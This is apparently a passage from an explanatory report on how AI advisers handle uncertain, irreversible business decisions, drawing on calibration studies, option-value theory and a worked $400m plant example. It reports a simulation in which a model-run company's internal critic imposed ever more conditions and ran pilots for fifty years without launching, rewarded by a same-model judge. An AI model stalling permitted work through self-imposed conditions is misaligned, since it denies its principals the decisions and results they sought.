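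"Returns could vary" avoids false precision because it is true whatever happens, but it gives the client no reason to build, wait or drop the project. It omits the exact loss under weak demand and the exact break-even probability, both of which the adviser knows. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* notes that researchers generally need clearly described events and numerical probabilities to measure accuracy, while most published forecasts are vague about both.

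### How to score a range

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated ranges. If an adviser's 90% ranges are sound, their coverage should be about 90%. But coverage alone is easy to game. An adviser could reach 90% by giving an absurdly wide range nine times out of ten and an absurdly narrow one the tenth time.

The interval score also takes width into account:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the truth falls outside

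Here α is the share of cases in which the range may miss. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance outside the range adds 20 points to the score, and lower scores are better.

| 90% range | True value | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 70 | 20 | 20 × 10 = 200 | 220 |
| 20 to 90 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 40 to 60 | 55 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The narrow range scores better when it contains the truth and much worse when it doesn't. This scoring rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster moves the upper end of a range outward by one unit. This always adds 1 point for width, and it saves 20 points if the truth lies beyond the new end. The move improves the expected score if the forecaster thinks the chance of that is more than one in 20. The best range therefore leaves a 5% chance above it and, by the same reasoning, 5% below, as an honest 90% range should.

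A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true beliefs. The Brier score is a proper rule for single probabilities. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. If the score were the absolute difference instead, it would reward exaggeration, because someone who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a score of 0.42 from saying so and 0.30 from claiming certainty.

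The range from $50m to $200m for the plant's actual result would score 6,150 whether demand turned out strong or weak, because the result would fall $300m outside it either way. The range from −$250m to $500m would score 750. Every probability between 0.3 and 0.9 gives each outcome more than a 5% chance, so the wide range represents the uncertainty accurately whichever probability is right. But it only repeats the two possible results, which the managers already know, so it doesn't help them decide.

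### How often models' ranges contain the truth

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 numerical questions, asking for a 90% range on each. Software generated the questions from news articles. One was about the shortfall in the world's silver supply in 2025, in millions of ounces. About a quarter of the questions concerned business, finance and technology. The answers dated from September 2025 to January 2026, and the test included only models whose documented knowledge ended before that period. In the main version, models could search about 320,000 news articles repeatedly before answering.

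The models' ranges should have contained the correct answer 90% of the time, but no model reached that rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance could move the best figure by about 2.5 points either way, far too little to explain its 11-point shortfall.

Qin and Andriushchenko also calculated the interval score, using logarithms so that questions with answers in the billions would not dominate it. The scores showed differences that can't be seen from coverage alone. GPT-5.1 covered slightly fewer answers than GPT-5.4 but had a clearly better score, so its ranges were better placed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide ranges but still covered only 68% of answers.

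Coverage was much lower for large answers. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several covered less than half. Large quantities may simply be harder to forecast, so this doesn't prove that size itself is the cause. It is still a reason for caution in business advice, where many important figures are large.

More reasoning helped some models. In a version with a short background text and no search, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort. GPT-5.1's coverage peaked at 78% at medium effort and fell to 76% at high effort. When three models were asked for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, they gave wider ranges for higher confidence levels, but did not widen them enough, and the shortfall was largest at 95%. When the request didn't state a confidence level, coverage dropped from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4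 and from 74% to 67% for Opus 4.6. A manager who asks only for "a likely range" will therefore probably get one that is too narrow.

Coverage also fell as the number of search rounds rose, from about 86% after one round to 65% after five, probably because harder questions led to more searching. A longer search is therefore no reason to trust a range more. However, every model tended to give wider ranges where its estimates were further off, so the width of a range gave some indication of the likely error.

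The benchmark's filter missed some questions that need only recall. One of its three published examples asks how much yearly climate finance rich countries had agreed to provide by 2035, which governments had set at $300 billion in November 2024. Such questions make good coverage easier to achieve, so the shortfall on true forecasts may be larger than in the headline figures.

Newer models have done better on a different task. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked six models, the newest being GPT-6 Astra, to forecast the results of economic studies, nearly all randomised trials. Each model read the preregistered study plans and, without web access, gave an 80% range for each effect. For five models, the ranges contained the published result 74.7–82.9% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 80%. For GPT-5.1, the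 figure was 65.3%. Wider ranges again tended to go with larger errors.

Progress between model generations is only part of the explanation, because Opus 4.6 was among the five well-calibrated models yet fell 16 points short on the news questions. A registered plan describes the treatment, participants and outcome in detail, and Vivalt's forecasts tended to be better when the plan was longer. Economists have also published many comparable trials, from which a model can learn how large such effects usually are. The plant decision has neither a description that detailed nor a comparable published record. The results also came from at most 36 papers per model, too few to rule out moderate overconfidence.

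A range calculated from past data can be more accurate than one a model estimates. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o, now an old model, ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked for a forecast with an 80% range. Over 500 randomly chosen cases, the ranges contained about 69% of the actual returns. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the same ten years of data contained 78%. Returns were above GPT-4o's range in 19% of cases and below it in 11%, compared with 10% on each side for a balanced range. Its average forecast was 2.0%, but the average return was only 1.12%, so it was too optimistic on average even though it underestimated how often returns would be very high. Changing the prompt did not remove these patterns. Where past data exist, an adviser with a spreadsheet should calculate the range from them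 and explain any adjustment.

### A correction that needs comparable cases

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, offered an explanation for why models give ranges that are too narrow, and a way to correct them. Their benchmark, FermiEval, uses rough estimation questions from a science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, with answers to the nearest power of ten. They tested small, cheap models of the time, so the scores are out of date. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time, and requesting a higher confidence level barely increased that share. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when 90% confidence was requested, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

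Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it saw its beliefs through a tunnel. Suppose its training implies a broad spread of possible answers, but in each reply it uses a slice holding 65% of the probability as if that were the whole. Even a range spanning the entire slice would then cover only 65%, whatever confidence level the user requested. If the slice varies between replies, repeating the question should help. For a 90% range, the user would take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. The theory fits the finding that coverage stays flat as the requested confidence changes, but it is a hypothesis about behaviour, and nobody has observed such a slice inside a model.

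The correction, called conformal prediction, works whatever the cause of the overconfidence:

1. Collect past cases in which the model gave a 90% range and the truth is now known.
2. For each case, measure how far the truth fell outside the range, counting it as negative if the truth fell inside.
3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest. With n cases, take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
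4. Move both ends of the new range outward by that distance.

For example, with 19 past estimates of construction costs, the adviser would take the 18th distance. If that distance were $30m, a new range of $380m to $420m would become $350m to $450m. In FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the requested level and more than halved the average interval score at 99%.

The method's guarantee depends on assuming exchangeability, which means roughly that the new case could just as well have been any of the old ones. If so, when the old and new distances are ranked together, the new case's distance is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions. It then has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest, which gives 90% coverage.

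This reasoning fails for a unique decision. A 90% range needs at least nine past cases and a 99% range needs 99, but few firms have built nine plants of any kind, let alone nine for the first product of its type. The cases must also resemble the new one, and the sales and finance staff disagree about whether they do. Some people doubt that unique events can have probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report the reply that all events are unique in some way and everything depends on the class one assigns them to, which is true but doesn't tell the firm which launches to count.

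Even with plenty of cases, the guarantee covers only the average. If nine in ten of an adviser's estimates are routine, its ranges can contain the truth in 94% of the routine estimates and only 54% of the strategic ones, and still reach 90% overall. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment (2026)*, which applies the correction to weather-related power cuts, calls average coverage a weak guarantee when new data differ from the old in a known way. The correction therefore suits an adviser's recurring estimates, such as delivery times, much better than its forecast of demand for the new product.

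### How doubt disappears between steps

An agent could arrive at the figure of $127.4m without intending to claim that much precision. Suppose it reads both lists of launches and notices that they conflict. The spreadsheet cell holds only one number, so the agent enters a weighted average of 0.5032 and continues. The next step multiplies that number to get 127.4, and the step that drafts the memo receives the valuation with no record of the conflict.

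Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, trace overconfidence in later steps to the format in which earlier steps pass on their work. A search query, a command to a tool or a spreadsheet entry records what the agent chose but not how close the alternatives were, so a near-tie looks the same as a firm conclusion. In their experiments, attaching an uncertainty signal reduced this overconfidence for every model tested. They argue that a single confidence score is only a partial remedy because it omits the reason for the doubt. It could mark 0.5032 as shaky, but it would not show that the doubt comes from a dispute over which launches to count.

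*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can be well calibrated at each step but poorly calibrated over the whole task, because errors in different steps are connected, so checking each step separately is not enough. If each of five steps is right 90% of the time, the chance that all five are right is 59% when the errors are independent, but it can be anywhere from 50% to 90% depending on how the errors coincide. In experiments with four models, pooling the results from all stages hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

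The Notre Dame team that described confidence laundering has since proposed a way to preserve uncertainty from one step to the next. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passes on a list of candidate answers instead of a single answer. Each candidate comes with a probability and a compressed record of the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which a language model computes its output. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the probabilities. In one variant, it first mixes the inherited probabilities with those based on the new evidence. If a candidate's inherited probability is 0.6, its probability based on the new evidence is 0.2, and both have equal weight, the mixture is 0.4. The network then adjusts each candidate's probability up or down, and the revised list goes to the next step.

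The researchers tested LProp on four sets of questions with two small open models, against four other ways of tracking uncertainty. It gave the best answers in all eight combinations of model and question set, and was the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its lead in answer quality over the next best method was smallest on mathematics with one model (0.895 against 0.892) and largest with the other model on questions that require combining several documents (0.40 against 0.29). It also processed the least text. In a further comparison, LProp corrected more initial errors than versions that passed on only the probabilities or a short written summary, so the hidden states evidently carried useful information.

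These were short questions with known answers, and the list of candidates stays fixed after the first step. On open-ended questions, an "other" category reserves some probability for answers not on the list, but the method cannot identify a possibility that the first step missed. LProp also needs access to hidden states, which sellers of closed models generally don't provide. A cruder remedy for an adviser built on such a model is to enter both 0.3 and 0.9 in the spreadsheet and note where each came from. The valuation then ranges from −$25m to $425m, and the person drafting or reading the memo can see why.

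Uncertainty can also disappear within a single step, when a model reads all its evidence at once and writes down one forecast. In *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model judges each piece of evidence separately, and a fixed formula combines the judgments with a starting probability. Suppose the chance of strong demand starts at 50%, and an industry report is three times as likely to appear before strong demand as before weak demand. The formula raises the chance to 75%. If the agent counts the same report again after finding it quoted on another website, the chance rises to 90% without any new evidence. LEAP prevents this by grouping items that share a source, and a user can remove any item to see how the forecast changes. Given the same evidence, LEAP did better than a single reading on most measures of accuracy and calibration. It still needs a starting probability, so for the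 plant it would expose the dispute between the departments but not settle it.

### The case for precise numbers

There is strong evidence against making advice vague to avoid false precision. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions about world politics, which volunteers made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. They scored the original percentages, rounded them to coarser categories and scored them again. With two categories, every forecast below 50% became 25% and every forecast above it became 75%. Rounding made the scores worse, so the extra digits carried useful information.

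| Rounded to | Average rise in Brier score, all forecasters | Average rise, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories, like "we judge that" | 31.4% | 562.0% |
| Three categories, like low, medium and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Seven official phrases of US intelligence | 0.7% | 6.1% |

A rise in the Brier score means a loss of accuracy. The loss averaged 1.9% but varied too much across questions to rule out chance, though better forecasters clearly lost more. Friedman and colleagues estimate that the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability. They also describe a case in which vagueness may have done damage. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30% but wrote to President Kennedy of "a fair chance", which he took as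 encouragement.

The very large percentage losses for superforecasters can mislead, because their original errors were so small that even a modest increase is a large percentage. Their median losses were much lower, at 142% for two categories and 55% for three. Superforecasters also gained most from precision near 0 and 100%. With seven equal categories, they lost 86% on average at the two extremes but only 1.8% in the middle category (43% to 56%). For forecasters as a whole, losses were not concentrated at the extremes, averaging 3.4% there and 4.3% in the neighbouring categories.

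These results show that numbers about one-off political events are not always spurious, and they are strong evidence against vague wording such as "returns could vary". They are much weaker evidence about deep uncertainty, because the forecasts were made an average of 76 days before a question closed, every question had a clear yes-or-no answer, and none ran for several years.

The rounding method also doesn't cover the situation the plant's managers face. It replaces each category with its midpoint, which is the average if the probability is equally likely to lie anywhere in the category. That is reasonable when the forecaster had an exact figure and someone else rounded it. But the managers' adviser never had an exact figure, so its set of probabilities from 0.3 to 0.9 is not a rounded 0.6.

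Developers can use Friedman and colleagues' method to test whether an adviser's precision is justified. They take its past forecasts on questions with known answers, round them to the nearest ten percentage points and compare the scores. The finer digits carried information only if rounding lowers accuracy, in which case the adviser should keep them for questions of that kind. Passing this test on next quarter's sales would not by itself justify an estimate of 50.32% for the plant.

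## Irreversibility and the value of waiting

An unfounded probability does the most damage when the firm cannot undo the resulting choice. Irreversibility is how hard a choice is to undo, measured by the money and time needed to return to the earlier position. Sometimes no amount of either is enough, so an adviser also has to ask whether returning is possible at all.

| Decision | What going back would take | What the firm may never recover |
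|---|---|---|
| Building the plant | No buyer for the concrete and pipework | $250m if demand is weak, because the plant is then worth $150m |
| A merger | Years of separating staff, systems and contracts | Customers and staff who left, and secrets the partners shared |
| Mass layoffs | Months of hiring and training | The knowledge of people who have taken other jobs |
| A public promise | A short statement, then claims from those who relied on it | Belief in the next promise |
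| The pilot | Stopping it | Up to $30m, and secrecy about the plan |

Layoffs are only partly reversible, because the firm can hire again but will mostly hire different people. Many decisions become irreversible in stages. Two firms can abandon merger talks at little cost. Abandoning a signed agreement costs more, and once the firms have combined their computer systems, they can hardly undo the merger at all. An adviser that calls the whole merger irreversible doesn't tell the managers which steps would be hard to undo.

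How much is at stake in a decision is separate from whether it can be reversed. A treasurer who moves $400m into short-term government bonds can sell them the next day, but an employee can't undo the much smaller act of deleting the only copy of a product's test results.

Irreversibility also differs from sunk cost, which is money already spent that nobody can recover. Before the firm builds, it has good reason to be cautious because it could not get the $400m back. After it builds, letting the $400m influence any further choice is the sunk-cost fallacy. *KWBench* (2026), a test of whether models recognise problems in office work, includes a company that has spent $5m on a loyalty platform. The platform is 90% complete, needs another $950,000 and no longer has a market. A good answer has to call the $5m irrelevant and weigh the $950,000 against what the platform could still earn.

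Being nearly finished can still matter, because it lowers the remaining cost. Suppose the firm has spent $300m on the plant when it learns that demand is weak and the finished plant would be worth only $150m. It should finish if the remaining cost is $100m, but stop if it is $200m.

### What a year's wait is worth

Suppose for now that there is no rival. Building at once is still worth 750p − 250, in millions of dollars. If the firm waits a year, it learns the level of demand and builds only if demand is strong. It then gains 900 − 400 = 500 with probability p, one year from now:

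value of waiting = 500p / 1.1 = 454.5p

This assumes that the cost and the two valuations stay the same for a year. Building now breaks even at p = 1/3, but it beats waiting only when 750p − 250 exceeds 454.5p, which requires p to be above 0.85. At p = 0.5, building now is worth $125m and waiting is worth $227m. A memo that compared only "build" with "drop" would recommend building and leave out an option worth $102m more.

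This gap depends on how irreversible the plant is. Suppose the firm could sell the plant if demand turned out to be weak. At p = 0.5, building now would be worth more than waiting if the sale brought in more than about $355m in today's money. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (2024) reaches a similar result for a buyer who can exchange an unfamiliar product for a familiar one for a fee. The higher the fee, the more likely the buyer is to choose the familiar product from the start.

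### Learning and postponing

Economists use "option value" for two different amounts. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), studied choices such as whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore. They identified a benefit, now called quasi-option value, from keeping the choice open while information arrives. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), valued the whole gain from being able to postpone an investment, minus the cost of delay. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) says that writers sometimes confuse option value with quasi-option value.

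Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, separate learning from delay by comparing three plans. For the plant at p = 0.5, rounded to the nearest million, they are worth:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Build now | $125m |
| Decide now to build in a year, whatever happens | $114m |
| Wait a year, learn demand, then decide | $227m |

The second and third plans build no earlier than next year, so the difference in their value is due to learning alone. That difference, $114m before rounding, is the quasi-option value. Delay by itself costs $11m, the difference between the first two plans, so the full gain from postponing is $102m. An adviser that quoted $114m as the benefit of waiting would have left out the cost of delay, which can be far larger than $11m when a competitor is close.

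The prospect of learning does not always justify a smaller commitment today. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) found that it does so for every kind of information only under a restricted class of preferences. In the economic model of *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026), more precise information can even make collapse more likely, because people act on it in ways that cause the collapse. A firm that depends on nervous lenders might face this problem if a year of market research produced one bad quarter of results and the lenders responded by withdrawing their funding.

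### How far above its cost a project should be worth

The plant has a single date on which demand becomes known. In most markets news keeps arriving, and a firm that could build in any year needs a rule for when to stop waiting. Dixit and Pindyck let a project's worth, V, drift and fluctuate at random. If building costs I, the firm should build when V first reaches:

V* = I × b / (b − 1)

Here b, a number above 1, is the percentage by which the value of the unused opportunity rises when V rises by 1%. At the threshold, the opportunity must be worth what the firm would gain by building, V* − I, and the two values must rise by the same amount for each extra dollar of V. That dollar adds one dollar to the gain from building and b(V* − I)/V* dollars to the value of the opportunity. Setting these amounts equal gives the formula.

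The value of b is the root above 1 of this equation:

½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − d)b − r = 0

The discount rate is r, and the volatility σ measures the size of the yearly random swings in V. The payout rate d is the finished project's yearly earnings as a share of its worth, and the firm misses these earnings while it waits. If r and d are both 4% and volatility is 20%, the equation reduces to 0.02b(b − 1) = 0.04, so b = 2. The project must then be worth twice its cost, so the firm should not build a $400m plant until the plant is worth $800m. Under the ordinary rule of accepting any project worth more than its cost, the firm would build it at $401m.

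These rates are separate from the 10% in the plant example, and the result is sensitive to them. At 10% volatility, the threshold for a $400m project falls to about $569m, and at 40% it rises to about $1.5bn. Nobody can observe the volatility of a market that does not exist yet, so an adviser that reported $800m as the threshold for a new product would be falsely precise, even though the underlying principle is sound.

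### When the probabilities are unknown

At the low end of the plant's range for p, 0.3, waiting without a rival is worth $136m and building now is worth −$25m, so waiting is $161m better. At the high end, 0.9, waiting is worth $409m and building now is worth $425m, so waiting costs the firm $16m. An adviser can report both differences without choosing a value for p.

Ferrari, Li and Riedel (2020), in *A Knightian Irreversible Investment Problem*, show how to calculate an investment plan for a firm that considers a set of probabilities and prepares for the worst case. Nishimura and Ozaki had earlier found, in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2007), that greater risk raises the value of an investment opportunity, because the firm can profit from good outcomes and decline to invest in bad ones. But when the probabilities are unknown, a wider set of them lowers that value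 for a cautious firm. If p were known to be 0.5, the chance to wait would be worth $227m, but a firm that plans for the lowest p in its range can count on only $136m.

However, caution does not always favor waiting. Jianjun Miao and Neng Wang, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (2011), showed that unknown probabilities can delay a commitment or hasten it, depending on whether they affect the payoff from committing more than the payoff from waiting. For the plant, uncertainty about demand mostly affects the payoff from building, which is a reason to wait, but the rival could reduce the payoff from waiting, which is a reason to build sooner.

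### Waiting can be irreversible too

Suppose the rival takes the market during the year with probability q, which would make the firm's opportunity worthless. Waiting is then worth $454.5m × p × (1 − q). At p = 0.5, this is less than the $125m from building now if q is above 45%. In general, building now beats waiting when q is above 0.55/p − 0.65, provided p is above 1/3.

Here q should be the chance of losing the market if demand is strong, because waiting pays nothing if demand is weak. Rivals are presumably more likely to enter strong markets, so an estimate based on how often they enter markets of all kinds would be too low.

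This also shows how deep uncertainty can favour commitment. Suppose everyone agreed that p was 0.5, but q could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Building now would be worth $125m in expectation whatever the rival did, while waiting could be worth as little as $68m or as much as $182m. A firm that compared the lowest values would build. A recommendation to wait because too little is known therefore needs its own evidence.

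The pilot removes the rival from the problem. If it takes a year, it is worth 454.5p − 30:

| Probability of strong demand | Build now | Wait, no rival | Pilot | Chance of a rival above which building now beats waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −$25m | $136m | $106m | None, because building loses money |
| 0.5 | $125m | $227m | $197m | 45% |
| 0.7 | $275m | $318m | $288m | 14% |
| 0.9 | $425m | $409m | $379m | Building now is always better |

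The pilot makes money across the whole range and beats building now for any p below about 0.74. At p = 0.5, it also beats waiting if the chance of a rival is above 13%.

### "Pilot early, commit late"

Tewari (2026) makes the general case for small trials in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, using the example of a company deciding whether to install an AI system. The company can deploy now, wait or run a pilot. Deploying now brings immediate benefits but captures only part of later technical progress, because the company has built its work around today's system. Waiting lets the company see how the technology develops before it decides. A pilot also keeps that choice open, and it builds skills that make a later deployment worth more. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of those skills is greater than the pilot's cost.

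In one of Tewari's examples, the company expects the technology to become 80% better. If its system would gain a fifth of that improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117 in the model's units, waiting is worth 0.014 and deploying is worth −0.098. If the system would gain four fifths, deploying is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. So the advice in the title holds only under certain conditions, mainly that early commitment locks the company in and that what it learns from the pilot still applies if the technology changes.

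The numbers are illustrative, and the paper discloses that Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI companies. Like the plant example, the model treats the amount learned as certain, but a real pilot in one friendly city could suggest strong demand that doesn't exist elsewhere. The main model also leaves out competition. An extension subtracts a cost for late entry, which favours earlier deployment, as in the plant example.

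A more practical objection is that a company can keep running pilots and never decide. *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026) had language models play a company through nine periods from 1990 to 2040. In one of four runs, an internal critic set numerical conditions that each project had to meet before the company would build anything. The company ran small trials for fifty simulated years and never released a product. The judge, played by the same model as the company, gave this run the highest average score for the historical periods, because the scoring rewarded discipline and had no penalty for missing a market. Four runs with different set-ups cannot show how common this is, but it is plausible that a reviewer who marks down bold claims and never counts missed opportunities will teach an adviser to recommend another pilot.

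Tewari's remedy is to name in advance which observation would lead to full deployment and which would end the pilot. For the plant, the adviser would have to say, before the sales figures arrive, what level of pilot sales counts as strong demand.

### Does optimisation commit too early?

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that AI systems are badly suited to irreversible decisions because of how they optimise. An irreversible commitment removes the option to act differently later, so a rational decision-maker should require more than a positive expected value before making one. Li argues that standard optimisation treats the decision as a single calculation and gives too little weight to what the commitment rules out, so the optimiser commits "too early, too aggressively". Li concludes that people should lead such decisions, with AI in support.

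The plant example supports this argument only in part. An adviser that compares only building the plant and dropping it will commit too early at p = 0.5, but the error comes from leaving out the option to wait and then decide. The $227m for waiting is also an expected value, calculated in the usual way, and Dixit and Pindyck's threshold is the solution to an optimisation problem.

Liu and colleagues show that a system can optimise and still defer decisions. Their method identifies which opportunities are about to expire and which will remain. If the value of learning is at least as large as the possible loss from delay, the best current action is to deal with the expiring opportunities or move on to the next stage. They tested this on a simulated firm that orders stock from a cheap supplier with an early deadline and a more expensive one that accepts orders after a new forecast. A learning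 system that postponed its orders from the more expensive supplier earned more than one that was free to place them early. When Liu and colleagues added a large enough surcharge for late orders, early ordering became necessary in some situations, so always deferring was also wrong.

Li's stronger claim is that such decisions will resist automation however good the models become. Li bases this on theory about institutions and responsibility, which gives reasons for people to keep the final decision even if the adviser calculates option value perfectly. The theory does not show that current models commit too early, which would have to be tested by experiment.

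### How language models handle commitment

People often put more money into a failing project because they chose it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model, for this in 6,500 trials. The trials adapted a classic experiment in which a finance executive gives $10m to one of two divisions, sees the results and then divides another $20m between them.

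Acting alone, the model gave the original division less after bad results if it had made the first choice itself (an average of $4.65m of the $20m) than if a predecessor had ($5.18m), which is the opposite of what people do. After good results, it gave about $14m in both cases. As an adviser, in 500 trials it never endorsed an executive's plan to reinvest in a division that had done badly. The paper is unclear about what it counted as support when the executive proposed moving the money elsewhere, so those results are hard to use.

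The pattern changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision after bad results. They escalated in 99.2% of trials when they were equals and in 46.2% when one was in charge and the other advised. These figures need checking because the paper's table also lists them as the average share given to one division, which doesn't fit the overall average it reports.

In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce with a child's tuition to pay. On average, it gave that division 69% of a $50m budget. The experiment had no comparison group without these pressures, and the stock options gave the character a selfish reason to favour the division, so the result may reflect faithful role-play more than a bias about past spending. The result is still a reason not to give an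 adviser the persona of the project's founder.

Newer tests also disagree, probably in large part because their tasks differ. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found almost no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Mentioning past investment changed how often the model chose to continue by at most 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 in people. But the scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, so the model did not have to work this out. *CogBias* (2026), by contrast, cites earlier work in which models recommended continuing failing projects once the prompt mentioned sunk costs.

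In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave agents a task closer to an adviser's research, which was to answer questions by searching a small set of invented documents. Some agents started with a record of ten search steps along a dead end, and others with a record of ten neutral steps. The dead end made eight of nine models less likely to switch to a productive line of search. The drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points for seven of them, including 15 for Claude Opus 5. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87% of trials after the neutral record and 23.5% after the dead end.

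Telling the agents that someone else had done the earlier work made no detectable difference. This suggests that the cause differs from the pride or sense of responsibility that psychologists have proposed for people. The agents seem to stay on the same course because of what the record contains.

Xiao and Yu also changed the order of search results. Putting a document that supported a wrong answer first made nearly all the models more likely to adopt that answer. When the models received all the evidence without searching, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. For a $400m decision, it would therefore be sensible to give the collected documents to a fresh copy of the adviser, without the search history, and compare its recommendation with the original adviser's. Nobody has tested this on strategy memos.

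Other experiments confirm that models differ. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents that had to choose repeatedly between two helpers often settled on one within the first few of 50 rounds, sometimes the worse one, and never reconsidered. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stuck to its goals about as much as people do, and GPT-5 did so more. Models can also explore for too long. In an example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), an untrained model found the best of 14 options early but paid to inspect all of them, which cost 134 and left it with a net loss of 41. After training, it stopped after eight inspections, chose the same option and finished with a gain of 66.

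### What an irreversibility notice should state

The managers need to see what each option would close off, and the calculations for the plant show which facts matter. An irreversibility notice is a short entry beside an option that states these facts. For "build now", it could read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is lost | $400m, and the chance to decide after demand is known |
| When | On signing the construction contract |
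| Cost of return | No way back; under weak demand the firm is left $250m worse off |
| What waiting would teach | Whether demand is strong, within a year; worth $23m to $152m, depending on p |
| What delay forfeits | Up to $39m from starting a year later, and possibly the whole market |

The last two entries cover the whole range for p. The chance of losing the market is described in words because nobody has a figure for it. The adviser can add that at p = 0.5, a chance above 45% would favour building now, which gives the managers a specific figure to debate.

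The option "Wait a year" also needs a notice that the firm may lose the market at a time the rival chooses, and that the cost of winning it back is unknown. Without this second notice, all the warnings would be against acting, as they were in Ghosh's simulated company.

Where a notice appears may matter as much as what it says. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, gave agents puzzles in which reading a record could remove an option they needed. In one, a dance goes ahead only if a dragon's head was on a van, and the agent can travel back in time to load it. But anything the agent has read must stay true, so once it has seen a photo of the head still in the hall, it can no longer load it.

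Claude Haiku 5.5 read the harmful records in 28% of trials, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56%, although all three played almost perfectly without the rule. One general reminder in the instructions removed a third to a half of these mistakes. Repeating the reminder under every record cut the error rates to 3%, 6% and 1%, respectively, and notes that named exactly what each record would lock did about equally well. The older GPT-4o-mini did not improve with any of these additions.

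These puzzles were for agents, so they do not show how managers read warnings. They suggest that developers should make the adviser complete a notice for every option before making a recommendation, instead of telling it once to consider irreversibility. People also need the specific facts, because they cannot check a warning that only says a choice may be hard to reverse.

Sometimes the adviser cannot say what the firm would learn by waiting. In that case, waiting has no option value, and at p = 0.5 a year's delay would cost the firm $11m even if no rival appeared.

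## Presenting several futures and choosing among options

The plant's managers have four options and no defensible probability for either strong demand or the rival's arrival. The adviser can still work out what each option would earn in each future that matters. A future, also called a scenario, is one internally consistent account of how the world may turn out. Three are enough for the plant. The payoffs below are in millions of dollars at today's value:

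| Option | Strong demand, no rival | Strong demand, rival enters if the firm waits | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 500 | 500 | −250 |
| Wait a year | 454.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the pilot | 424.5 | 424.5 | −30 |
| Drop the project | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weak demand needs only one column because the rival makes no difference there: a firm that has waited would not build anyway.

### Futures, forecasts and sensitivity tests

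A forecast is what someone expects to happen, or how likely they think it is, while a future only has to be possible and worth preparing for. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) similarly distinguishes prediction from foresight, which explores a range of outcomes, including unexpected ones. The paper also warns that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. For instance, a rival that hears of a confident forecast of strong demand may decide to enter the market.

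A sensitivity test changes one input and holds the others fixed. If the plant cost 10% more, for example, the expected value of building at p = 0.5 would fall from $125m to $85m. Such tests are an easy way to find out which inputs matter, but they are less good at describing the world, where inputs move together. A boom that raised demand could also raise the price of steel and attract the rival.

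Many business memos instead use a best, base and worst case. For building now, the best case is a gain of $500m, the worst is a loss of $250m and the base case is somewhere between. The rival is missing from all three because it hurts only a firm that waits. Under strong demand, building earns $500m whether or not a rival was about to enter. Cases made by varying the results of one plan can therefore leave out the future that would most hurt the alternative.

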